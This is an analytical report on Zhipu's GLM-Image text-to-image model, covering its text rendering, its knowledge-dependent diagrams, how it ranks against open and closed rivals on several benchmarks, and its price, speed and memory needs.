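GLM-Image may be weak on attributes because its decoder never receives the prompt and has to get details such as colours and icons from the coarse plan. One BizGenEval prompt, for example, specifies a burnt-orange title bar, a dark teal bar below it and a row of exactly seven pink tiles, each with a different icon. The published code confirms that the decoder works this way, but the effect on the attribute score is a guess.

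The English version of X-Omni, whose tokenizer Zhipu reused, scored 0.900 on the English half of LongText-Bench but only 8.0 for text and 5.6 for attributes on BizGenEval's easy questions. GLM-Image and X-Omni thus both do well on passages of a few sentences and badly on full documents, which fits the idea that a coarse plan works poorly for crowded pages. However, several pure diffusion models, including FLUX.1-dev, also score near zero, so a plan made of semantic tokens is not the only possible cause.

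### Training rewards

During training, Zhipu rewarded both parts of GLM-Image for text that OCR could read correctly, which is close to what CVTG-2K measures. This may have improved short, separate texts more than dense pages. Zhipu has not said what texts it used, so outsiders can't check this.

GLM-Image leads on the newer test by Liang and colleagues, so it probably didn't just learn the quirks of one OCR program. But the texts in that test are short too, so the result doesn't show how well the model renders long paragraphs.

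A model with a high CVTG-2K score can do well or badly on documents. Emu3.5, another open model, has the same word accuracy as GLM-Image, 0.912, and scores 33.6 on BizGenEval's easy text questions. The 8-billion-parameter version of SenseNova-U1 has a word accuracy of 0.940 and scores 74.6.

### One run, with unknown settings

All of GLM-Image's BizGenEval scores come from a single set of 400 pictures. *SenseNova-U1* lists the same scores but copies them from the original results, so it doesn't confirm them. A second run with Zhipu's recommended settings would be more useful than any of the explanations above.

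Picture size could affect the results. Microsoft's sample command sets each picture's size to match the original design, and the sample entry in its data description is 2,400 by 1,800 pixels. At that size, GLM-Image would need a plan of about 75 × 56 = 4,200 tokens, slightly beyond the range of 1,024 to 4,096 that Zhipu gives. Li and colleagues do not state which sizes they used for GLM-Image.

Prompt length is a less likely cause. Zhipu measured the model's speed with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, so most of BizGenEval's prompts are within the model's intended use.

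### Posters, menus, comics and timetables

Individual trials show more clearly what the mistakes look like. Wiro, a company that offers GLM-Image through its service, published a review, *GLM-Image*, with one picture for each of six prompts. Wiro has a commercial interest in the model and judged the results by eye, but it included its prompts and described the faults.

| Picture | What worked | Faults |
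|---|---|---|
| Streetwear poster | Crisp headline, readable sizes | Uneven spacing in the row of sizes |
| Heat-pump infographic | Legible labels | "Heat" in the title became "Heal" |
| Café menu | Readable heading, items and prices | None reported |
| Three-panel comic | Clean dialogue | "DAY 3" became "DAY 3/" |
| Departures board | Believable rows and columns | Odd spacing around the colon in some times |
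| Phone settings screen | Readable main text | None reported |

The menu, which Wiro considered the most usable result, had to include a heading, five items with prices and a note about oat milk. That is about 80 characters, half as many as in the single BizGenEval paragraph about concentration. The trial fits both sets of test results, since GLM-Image did well on a modest amount of text in separate pieces.

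The heat-pump title's score depends on the scoring method. The prompt asked for "How a Heat Pump Moves Heat". If only one "Heat" turned into "Heal", the title would still get full marks under CVTG-2K's formula, because the word "heat" occurs elsewhere in it. It would fail a BizGenEval question about the exact title, which is the more useful result for a teacher who wants to print the diagram.

The departures board was an easier task than it looks, because Wiro asked for eight rows of "plausible entries" without supplying flight numbers, destinations or times. Almost any readable row was acceptable. A real timetable would require every entry to be correct and in the right row. Wiro advises against using the model for schedules that people will rely on.

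Wiro's settings may also have worsened the results. Wiro used 30 denoising steps, rather than the 50 in Zhipu's sample code, and made pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. None of the printed prompts puts the requested text in quotation marks, although the review mentions that advice. Unless Wiro's service adds the marks, the glyph encoder received nothing and the spelling came from the plan alone. Getting most of six pictures right that way would be fairly impressive, and "Heal" might not have appeared if the prompts had included the marks.

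### Other scripts

None of these results shows how GLM-Image handles Arabic, Hindi, Korean or other scripts. *UltraText Bench* compares ten text-rendering tests, including itself and the two that Zhipu cites, and all ten use English, Chinese or both. The glyph encoder reads bytes, so it accepts text in any script, but the rest of the model would still need to know the letter shapes.

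## Can it supply facts that the prompt leaves out?

On its own, GLM-Image probably supplies few of the facts that a prompt leaves out. Zhipu reported no dedicated test of knowledge in its release, and the model scored close to zero on BizGenEval's knowledge questions. It did better on GenExam, a set of exam-style drawing tasks, scoring 46 out of 100, which is good for an open model but about half the score of the best closed ones. Zhipu recommends having a language model expand each prompt first. Results for other image models suggest that this step can supply much of the missing knowledge, though the pictures often still contain mistakes.

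### What Zhipu offered as evidence

Zhipu bases its claims about GLM-Image's knowledge on sample pictures and on the fact that the model was derived from a language model. The repository page, *GLM-Image*, has a gallery headed "T2I with dense text and knowledge", where T2I stands for text-to-image. The only detailed text-to-image prompt on the page is for the raspberry recipe card, and it already contains every quantity and step. A gallery can't show how often the model fails, and without the prompts a reader can't tell whether the model supplied a fact or copied it from the prompt.

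GLM-Image's autoregressive generator started out as GLM-4-9B, a language model that had learned many facts from text, and some of that knowledge may have survived the training on images. But a model can store a fact in a form that it uses to write text and hardly uses to generate images.

*Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on WISE-Verified, a test whose prompts require knowledge of culture, time, space, biology, physics or chemistry. A typical prompt asks for Einstein's favourite instrument without naming the violin. BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images, scored 0.352 out of 1 when it drew directly from the prompt and 0.628 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The model had the same training both times, so the images it drew directly left out much of what it had learned.

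GLM-Image's published pipeline has no such writing step between the prompt and the plan. GLM-Image is not in the WISE-Verified table, so we don't know how much the lack of this step hurts its results.

Being built from a language model also does little to set GLM-Image apart, because Qwen-Image reads its prompts through Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Qwen-Image scored 0.510 on WISE-Verified, well above BAGEL's direct attempt, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.876.

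### The reasoning part of OneIG-Bench

Zhipu's technical blog includes reasoning scores from OneIG-Bench, which are the closest thing to a knowledge score in Zhipu's own results. In English, GLM-Image scored 0.298, below Qwen-Image (0.306) and Seedream 4.5 (0.350). In Chinese, it scored 0.284, the highest of the open models listed but below Seedream 4.5 and Nano Banana Pro.

These scores measure similarity to a written answer, not the share of correct facts. The gap of 0.008 between GLM-Image and Qwen-Image is about 6% of the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the best system in the original comparison, which is too little to show that Qwen-Image knows more. Still, if GLM-Image had the significant advantage over such models that Zhipu claims in knowledge-intensive pictures, it should have led in both languages.

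### Exam questions and technical diagrams

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test, with 1,000 drawing tasks in ten subjects, from mathematics and chemistry to music and history. The prompts average 75 words and resemble school and university exam questions that ask for a drawing. Each task comes with a correct reference picture and about seven scoring points, such as whether a molecule contains exactly eight carbon atoms. GPT-5 compares the generated picture with the reference, answers yes or no on each point, and rates spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2.

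The strict score is the percentage of pictures that pass every point and get full marks on all three ratings. The relaxed score gives partial credit:

relaxed score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.1 × spelling + 0.1 × consistency + 0.1 × readability,

where correctness is the weighted share of scoring points that the picture satisfies, and the three ratings are presumably rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

GLM-Image's result comes from *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), a paper about a rival image model for science. The table also includes scores from Wang and colleagues' own comparison.

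| Model | Relaxed score | Strict score | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 93.0 | 70.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT Image 1 | 62.2 | 13.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Seedream 4.5 | 59.5 | 12.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| S1-Omni-Image | 53.2 | – | *S1-Omni-Image* |
| GLM-Image | 46.1 | – | *S1-Omni-Image* |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.3 | 2.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 35.3 | 1.5 | Wang and colleagues |
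| Qwen-Image | 23.8 | – | *S1-Omni-Image* |

This is the best outside evidence that GLM-Image can supply facts that other open models can't. It scores nearly twice as high as Qwen-Image in the same paper. It also scores higher than every open model that Wang and colleagues tested, but that comparison is less reliable because the scores come from two different papers.

Under the formula, a relaxed score of 46.1 means that GLM-Image's pictures satisfied between 23% and 66% of the scoring points by weight. The share is 23% if spelling, consistency and readability were all perfect, and 66% if all three were rated zero. Its strict score would probably be in single figures, since FLUX.2-dev scored 2.4 with a similar relaxed score and Seedream 4.5 scored 12.3 with a much higher one.

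GenExam also mixes the two senses of knowledge, because its prompts state some facts and leave others out. One task is to draw a diagram of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between nerve cells. The prompt specifies that the diagram should show more neurotransmitter being released, more receptors on the receiving cell, and more sodium and calcium ions flowing into it. According to *S1-Omni-Image*, GLM-Image's version was cluttered and monotonous in colour, while Qwen-Image's had blurred text and failed to show the contrast. Since the prompt already contained the main facts, GLM-Image's trouble was at least partly with drawing. The example comes from a competitor that chose which pictures to print.

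The same paper reports results for TechImage-Bench, which covers biological, engineering and general technical diagrams. Another language model, o4-mini, marks each picture against a list of yes-or-no criteria. GLM-Image scored 54.5 and Qwen-Image 51.1, a much smaller lead than on GenExam. GPT Image 2 scored 83.9.

*S1-Omni* (2026), a later paper from the same project, repeats all these scores for GLM-Image, so the two papers count as one measurement. Both papers give Nano Banana 2 a CVTG-2K word accuracy of 77.88%. Zhipu reports exactly that figure for Nano Banana Pro, which it labels "Nano Banana 2.0", so the S1 team appears to have copied the number and attached it to the wrong Google model. GLM-Image's CVTG-2K score also matches Zhipu's. Zhipu's release has no GenExam score, so the S1 team most likely ran that test itself.

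GLM-Image's relaxed score of 46 on GenExam is compatible with its knowledge score of about 0.4 out of 100 on BizGenEval. Under BizGenEval's penalty, a model that answered about a quarter of the easy questions correctly, at random, would get about the same score. The rankings are harder to reconcile, because Qwen-Image-2512 beats GLM-Image on BizGenEval's knowledge questions but trails it on GenExam. GenExam gives partial credit and usually asks for a single diagram, while BizGenEval asks for whole slides and multi-panel figures, where GLM-Image's poor handling of dense text would also lower its score.

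### A map of the January sky

In *Z.ai's open source GLM-Image beats Google's Nano Banana Pro*, Franzen asked for an infographic of January's constellations without naming any of them. This is a purer case of missing facts, because the model had to know which constellations are visible in January, their names, how their stars are arranged, and which animal or figure each represents. Franzen estimated that GLM-Image delivered at most a fifth of the content.

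Franzen credited web search with much of Nano Banana Pro's better result, and search probably did help, for instance by finding a star chart. But the request didn't require current information. Orion, Taurus and Gemini are in the evening sky over the United States every January, so a model could have learned the answer from its training data. GLM-Image couldn't look the constellations up without search, but that doesn't explain why it hadn't learned them in training.

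Franzen used a demo version on Hugging Face, and his prompt put no names in quotation marks. If the demo ran the published code without rewriting the prompt, the glyph encoder had no text to encode. Some of the missing 80% may therefore have been constellations that the model knew but could not label legibly. Franzen also found the model's text rendering and instruction following far less accurate than he had expected from the benchmarks.

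### Moving the knowledge into the prompt

Zhipu recommends rewriting prompts with GLM-4.7 for better image quality. With that step, GLM-4.7 could have named each constellation, described its star pattern and put its name in quotation marks, so GLM-Image would only have had to draw the patterns and spell the names.

A teacher who wants a star chart needs GLM-4.7 and GLM-Image to produce a good one together, and it makes little difference which model supplied the facts about Orion. The source of the facts matters a good deal for Zhipu's claim that GLM-Image has an advantage over other image models, because a user could send the same prompt, expanded by GLM-4.7, to Qwen-Image or Z-Image. Once every model receives the facts, GLM-Image can only gain an advantage by drawing them better. Closed services often rewrite prompts automatically, so testing GLM-Image alone against Nano Banana Pro compares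 one component with a whole system.

The choice of rewriter can matter more than the decision to rewrite. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 very hard prompts covering nine abilities. It tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 on the original prompts and on versions rewritten by either PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting prompts, or GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI. The table shows strict scores, which count a picture only if it meets every hard requirement.

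| Ability | Original prompt | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Hidden calculation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Text | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Space and 3D | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| All nine abilities | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |

One calculation prompt calls for 23 dice that add up to 131. An image model given this prompt has to find a combination while it draws. If a language model first rewrites the prompt to specify sixteen sixes and seven fives, the image model only has to draw the right number of each. Similarly, a request for twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation" becomes a plain text-rendering task once the language model has written the lines. This might help GLM-Image with short texts, which it renders well when the prompt contains the exact words.

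On world knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 11 points, but more than four in five pictures still failed. Both rewriters made the results worse on spatial tasks. Hu and colleagues exclude a picture when their software can't locate the objects it needs to check, so the columns may not cover exactly the same tasks. That could affect small differences, but it is unlikely to explain the jump from 14.9 to 33.0. Hu and colleagues did not test GLM-Image, and nobody has published a comparable before-and-after result for it with GLM-4.7.

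### Why the gain varies

KVBench is closer to the diagrams that Zhipu recommends GLM-Image for. Zhao, Jin and colleagues built it for *Knowledge Visualization* (2026) from illustrations in more than 30 secondary-school textbooks, with 150 concepts in each of six subjects and prompts in English and Chinese. Each concept has a brief caption from the textbook, which tests what the model knows, and a detailed caption describing what the picture should contain, which tests whether the model can draw what it is told. A vision-language model checks each picture against a short list of facts, and the score is the percentage it finds correct.

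The team tested 14 models, but not GLM-Image. It also tried automatically expanding the brief captions before giving them to Qwen-Image. This raised the score from 20.09 to 36.17 in Chinese, but only from 25.74 to 28.12 in English.

The English half of the test may be part of the reason. Nano Banana Pro scored 63.29 for geography in Chinese and 14.00 in English, although the concepts were the same. If the model can draw a landform from a Chinese caption, it presumably has the knowledge to draw it from an English one, so something else must have lowered the English score. The automatic judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human experts on only about 80% of the answers.

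More detail can also make a model's results worse. Janus-Pro and OmniGen2, two of the weaker open models in the test, did worse with the detailed captions than with the brief ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. GLM-Image follows instructions much better than Janus-Pro on Zhipu's general tests, but it scores low on long, crowded prompts in BizGenEval, so a very long expansion might hurt it too.

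The gain was larger on an older version of WISE. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists 0.62 for Qwen-Image and 0.83 for a second entry that appears to be the same model with rewritten prompts. The chemistry score rose from 0.40 to 0.82. WISE prompts often depend on one unstated fact, such as the violin in the Einstein example, which a language model can supply in a few words. But a textbook diagram depends on many facts and the relations between them.

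### When the facts are in the prompt and the picture is still wrong

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tried to measure how many failures come from missing facts. It used 240 prompts that each depend on a specific piece of knowledge, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. Rewriting them as direct instructions that included the relevant facts raised the share of pictures that met every required condition from 27.1% to 40.8%.

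A simple model gives a sense of what that means. Let *k* be the share of cases in which the image model already has the facts, and *r* the share that it draws correctly once it has them. If rewriting supplied every missing fact and changed nothing else, the two pass rates would be *k* × *r* and *r*, so

*k* = 0.271 / 0.408 ≈ 0.66.

On this reading, the model lacked the facts in about a third of cases but drew 59% of the pictures wrongly even when it had them, so drawing was the bigger problem. Yu and colleagues warn against separating the two problems so neatly, because rewriting a prompt also changes the model's instructions.

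The largest reported gain, from 33.3% to 66.7%, is for prompts that only imply the facts they depend on, but it is weak evidence because it may rest on only three prompts. If the team drew one picture per prompt each time, the published percentages fit only one split of the 240 cases: 199 that openly call for a fact, 38 that require reasoning and 3 that imply a fact. In that case, the number of pictures that passed in the last group rose from one to two.

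In their wider results, models usually included the right objects but had more trouble with relations and annotations, including arrows, formulas and labels attached to the right part. GLM-Image's skill with lettering would help with only some of these problems. In KVBench, unreadable text made up 16% of Qwen-Image's failures and 20% of Z-Image's. The rest were missing or extra objects and faulty relations, which are errors a model can make even when it spells every label correctly.

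*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests image models on expert-written prompts for 1,300 published figures from the natural sciences. It scores the content that each prompt mentions separately from the content that appears only in the original figure. GPT Image 2, the best model tested, scored 0.664 on the first kind, which also includes layout, and 0.334 on the second, meaning it added about a third of the useful content that its prompts left out. Z-Image-Turbo scored 0.390 and 0.165. GLM-Image was not among the nine models tested. A low second score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because an illustration can be correct without every detail that the original artist included.

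KVBench would allow a similar separation for GLM-Image. Someone could run its 900 English concepts three times: with the brief captions, with the same captions expanded by GLM-4.7, and with the detailed captions that experts checked. The first run would test GLM-Image's own knowledge, the second the combination Zhipu recommends, and the third GLM-Image's ability to draw facts given in the prompt. All 2,700 pictures would take about 20 hours on a single H100 at the speed Zhipu gives for batches of four pictures at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

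## Where does it stand among open and closed image models?

GLM-Image is one of the better open models for rendering short text, but among the weaker recent image models overall. It came last of 18 on Qwen-Image-Bench, a broad test from Alibaba, and human experts rating the same models also ranked it last. At least two later open models with half as many parameters now match or beat its best-known text score. Zhipu's service is cheap, at 1.5 cents a picture, but the model is slow for people who run it themselves.

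### Following prompts, by Zhipu's own figures

Zhipu reports results on three general tests. DPG-Bench uses long prompts and checks whether the image shows the right objects, attributes and relations. TIIF-Bench tests how well models follow instructions of varying complexity, each written in a short and a long version. OneIG-Bench has five parts, and its overall score is their average. This table combines Zhipu's figures for GLM-Image with figures for rival models from *Mage-Flow*.

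| Model | OneIG-Bench, English / Chinese | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Bench, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 0.528 / 0.511 | 84.78 | 81.01 / 81.02 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.539 / 0.548 | 88.32 | 86.14 / 86.83 |
| Z-Image | 0.546 / 0.535 | 88.14 | 80.20 / 83.04 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.533 / 0.474 | 85.15 | 89.15 / 88.29 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.580 / 0.570 | 87.16 | – |

None of the five parts of the overall OneIG-Bench score measures beauty, though some press reports treated the score as a beauty rating. Even the style part measures only how well a model imitates a requested look.

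GLM-Image's average of 0.528 also hides how uneven its five scores are. They total about 2.640, of which English text and reasoning account for 1.267. That leaves about 1.37 for alignment, style and diversity together, compared with 1.50 for Qwen-Image. GLM-Image scores 0.078 higher than Qwen-Image on text but loses more than that on the other measures.

DPG-Bench is a poor guide to which models people prefer. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), HiDream.ai's technical report on a newer model, reports DPG-Bench scores of 85.98 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 88.32 for Qwen-Image. Yet the experts in Alibaba's test rated GPT Image 2 at 9.10 out of 10 and Qwen-Image at 2.70. GLM-Image's low DPG-Bench score is therefore weak evidence of how good its pictures look.

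UniGenBench++, another test of prompt following, shows larger gaps. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* lists GLM-Image at 67.23 for short English prompts and 75.48 for long ones, the lowest scores in its table. Qwen-Image scores 78.36 and 83.94, and Nano Banana Pro scores 92.72 and 94.20. The Nvidia team collected these figures from published reports and leaderboards, and used the lower one when sources disagreed. Longer prompts raise GLM-Image's score by about eight points and Z-Image's by nearly nine, so GLM-Image isn't unusual in doing better with detailed prompts.

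### A broad test from a competitor

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. The team works for Alibaba, which makes several of the models. Language models drafted the prompts, which cover 17 areas of creative work, and professional artists rejected or rewrote the weak ones.

A judge model scores each picture on up to 56 criteria, such as whether the colours match the prompt and whether animals have the right anatomy. Alibaba built the judge from its own vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on more than 130,000 prompt-picture pairs labelled by 80 people with art-academy degrees. At least three of them scored each pair, without knowing which model had made the picture.

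A picture gets 0 points for failing a criterion, 60 for passing and 100 for excelling. The scoring program leaves out criteria that don't apply and averages the rest, first into scores for 23 abilities and then into scores for five broad areas: quality, aesthetics, alignment, real-world fidelity and creative generation. The overall score is the average of the five area scores.

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Experts' rating out of 10 |
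|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 65.23 | 9.10 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 59.33 | 8.63 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 56.78 | 56.95 | 5.50 |
| GPT Image 1 | 54.07 | 54.24 | 5.25 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 52.06 | 51.32 | 5.45 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 50.81 | 51.35 | 3.37 |
| Qwen-Image | 49.23 | 48.48 | 2.70 |
| Kling Image 2.1 | 48.26 | 48.89 | 3.13 |
| GLM-Image | 48.19 | 47.86 | 2.40 |

GLM-Image's score of 48.19 implies that it passed between 48% and about 80% of the criteria, weighted as in the score. The share would be about 80% if it never excelled (48.19 / 60 ≈ 0.80) and 48% if it excelled at every criterion it passed.

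Last place also makes GLM-Image look worse than the judge's scores do. With Chinese prompts, it is only 0.07 points behind Kling Image 2.1, a closed model, and about one point behind Qwen-Image. It is 16.5 points behind GPT Image 2.

### Last overall, but first among the open models for text

The detailed scores are more useful for judging Zhipu's claims. The text rendering score combines the accuracy of the words with their layout, their font and the handling of more than one language. Information visualization measures whether a picture turns an abstract or scientific concept into a clear and accurate visual form, which is close to what Zhipu means by knowledge-intensive generation. These are the scores for English prompts:

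| Model | Text rendering | Information visualization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 80.6 | 85.1 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 65.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT Image 1 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| GLM-Image | 57.1 | 27.4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 46.2 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 41.3 | 26.2 |

On text, GLM-Image scored at least 11 points higher than the other three open models in the test. On the narrower criterion of text accuracy with Chinese prompts, it scored 56.79, compared with 50.09 for GPT Image 1 and 26.57 for HunyuanImage-3.0. These results are good evidence for Zhipu's claim about text because they come from a company with reason to favor its own models over Zhipu's.

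In information visualization, however, GLM-Image ranks second among the four open models in both languages. Its Chinese score of 27.61 is slightly below Qwen-Image-2512's 29.04. A score of 27.61 means that between 28% and 46% of the relevant pictures passed. GPT Image 2 scored 86.47, so at least two-thirds of its pictures must have excelled.

GLM-Image's overall position comes mostly from abilities other than text rendering. It has the lowest alignment score of the 18 models in both languages. For matching requested colours in English prompts, it scored 58.4 and Qwen-Image scored 66.9. The decoder has no access to the prompt, which may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues found a similar gap between text rendering and prompt following in their newer test.

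### Does the judge favour Alibaba?

Li, Hu and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with one based on experts' ratings of the same models. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's places in the two rankings,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A value of 1 means identical rankings. For the 18 models with Chinese prompts, the squared differences in rank add up to 74, which gives a value of 0.92. The largest differences are four places.

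The judge shows little sign here of favouring models from Alibaba, its maker. It ranked Qwen-Image-2512 12th, while the experts ranked it eighth, and it put the original Qwen-Image 16th, one place higher than the experts did. The experts also placed GLM-Image last in each of the five broad areas, so GLM-Image's position doesn't depend on the judge.

These checks are limited because Alibaba organised both the judge's training and the experts' ratings, and because a correlation between overall rankings doesn't show that the judge is right about a single criterion such as text accuracy. The test description also gives no image size for GLM-Image and doesn't mention the prompt rewriting that Zhipu recommends, which could have helped with the short prompts in particular.

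### Newer models have caught up on text

GLM-Image's word accuracy of 0.912 on CVTG-2K was a strong result for an open model in January 2026, but it is no longer the highest. The table lists published scores for several open models and their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Size | CVTG-2K word accuracy | LongText-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 8 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
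| HiDream-O1-Image | 8 | 0.913 | 0.979 |
| Emu3.5 | 32 | 0.912 | 0.976 |
| GLM-Image | 16 | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| Mage-Flow | 4 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| LLaDA-Image | 6 | 0.875 | 0.923 |

On CVTG-2K, SenseNova-U1.5 gets about 590 fewer words wrong than GLM-Image out of 16,200, a reduction of roughly 40%. It also does far better than GLM-Image on the dense documents in BizGenEval, so at least one open model now handles both kinds of text.

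HiDream-O1-Image effectively ties with GLM-Image on CVTG-2K, scoring 0.9128 to GLM-Image's 0.9116, a difference of about 20 words. On LongText-Bench it clearly leads in English, while its Chinese score of 0.978 nearly matches GLM-Image's 0.979. *HiDream-O1-Image* also describes a version with more than 200 billion parameters that scored 0.922 on CVTG-2K, so using 25 times as many parameters raised word accuracy by only one point.

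HiDream-O1-Image uses a single transformer that receives the words of the prompt and the noisy pixels together, without first compressing the picture. It has no plan made of semantic tokens and no glyph encoder. HiDream.ai attributes the accurate lettering to this design, but it also rewarded the model for text that OCR could read, as Zhipu did, so the design may not be the only cause. Either way, a model can reach a word accuracy of 91% without GLM-Image's two-part structure. HiDream-O1-Image came second to last among the six models compared earlier on UltraText Bench, which is a reason to doubt that these scores will carry over to crowded pages.

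Emu3.5 casts doubt on Zhipu's claim that GLM-Image ranked first among open models. It appeared in a 2025 paper, before GLM-Image came out. It matches GLM-Image's CVTG-2K score to three decimal places and scores higher on long English passages.

*Mage-Flow* is one of the few papers to measure how much reinforcement learning improves text rendering. With it, the model's score rose from 0.851 to 0.887 on CVTG-2K and from 0.904 to 0.944 on the long English passages in LongText-Bench. The team rewarded accurate text using a PaddleOCR model from the same family as the one CVTG-2K uses to read images. But LongText-Bench uses a different reader and the gain there was just as large, so the model probably learned to render text better, not only to suit PaddleOCR. Zhipu has published no such comparison for GLM-Image.

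Among the closed models, GPT Image 2 scores 0.900 on CVTG-2K and 0.960 on long English passages. On the long passages, Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image 3.0 scores 0.982, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scores 0.941, slightly below GLM-Image. Small differences between these scores mean little, because most of them come from the models' makers and GLM-Image's scores fell when the WeChat team ran the tests.

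Zhipu does not appear to have released a successor to GLM-Image. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, from November 2026, compares the latest models from Alibaba and ByteDance but still lists GLM-Image as Zhipu's only entry.

The same paper shows how much a model's standing can depend on the system around it. Nvidia's own image generator scored 0.841 on CVTG-2K by itself, and 0.925 when GPT-6 planned the work and the system kept the best of up to four candidates. On UniGenBench++ with short prompts, its score rose from 77.64 to 93.20, just above Nano Banana Pro. A similar system might help GLM-Image too, though generating four candidates one at a time would take more than four minutes on one H100.

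### Public votes

HiDream-O1-Image, under the code name "Peanut", ranked eighth on 5 May 2026 in the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. According to the announcement reproduced in *HiDream-O1-Image*, it was set to become the leading open model, ahead of Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev. The announcement doesn't mention GLM-Image, which suggests that GLM-Image was not among the arena's leading open models at the time. However, the omission doesn't establish where GLM-Image ranked, or whether the arena included it at all.

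The experts' rating of 2.40 out of 10 is therefore the clearest evidence of how people judge GLM-Image's pictures. The rating covers many kinds of creative work, so someone who only wants a sign with four correct words may reasonably give it less weight.

### Price, speed and memory

Zhipu charges $0.015 per picture for GLM-Image. When Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, it charged about $0.134 for a picture of up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, about nine times as much. OpenAI estimated the price of a high-quality square picture from GPT Image 1 at about $0.19 when it launched the model in April 2025.

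Nine attempts are worth a lot for short texts. At the WeChat team's lower figure for word accuracy, GLM-Image would get about 38% of eight-word pictures completely right. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one correct picture in nine would be

1 − (1 − 0.38)⁹ ≈ 99%.

For a 31-word paragraph, the same word accuracy gives each attempt about a 2% chance of success, and nine attempts about a 19% chance of at least one success. These figures are optimistic because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same prompt. Someone also still has to check every picture.

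Running GLM-Image on one's own hardware is slower and may not save money. An H100 takes 64 seconds to make a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, so a user would have to rent the chip for less than $0.84 an hour to beat Zhipu's price of $0.015 per picture. Making four pictures at a time cuts the time to about 27 seconds each and raises the break-even rent to $2.00 an hour. Privacy, or the freedom to modify the model, is often a better reason to run it locally.

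*Mage-Flow* reports 4.37 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 image on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and 0.59 seconds for its Turbo version, which needs four denoising steps. The standard version is therefore almost 15 times as fast as GLM-Image, even though it ran on weaker hardware, and its word accuracy on CVTG-2K is 2.5 points lower. It is much weaker at rendering Chinese text, scoring 0.823 on LongText-Bench.

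GLM-Image's 16 billion parameters take about 32 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, not counting working memory. That is too much for most home graphics cards unless the user compresses the model or moves parts of it in and out of memory. By the same arithmetic, Qwen-Image and its text encoder need 54 gigabytes, Z-Image and its encoder need 20, and HiDream-O1-Image needs 16. Mage-Flow's measured peak memory use, including working memory, is between 18 and 20 gigabytes.
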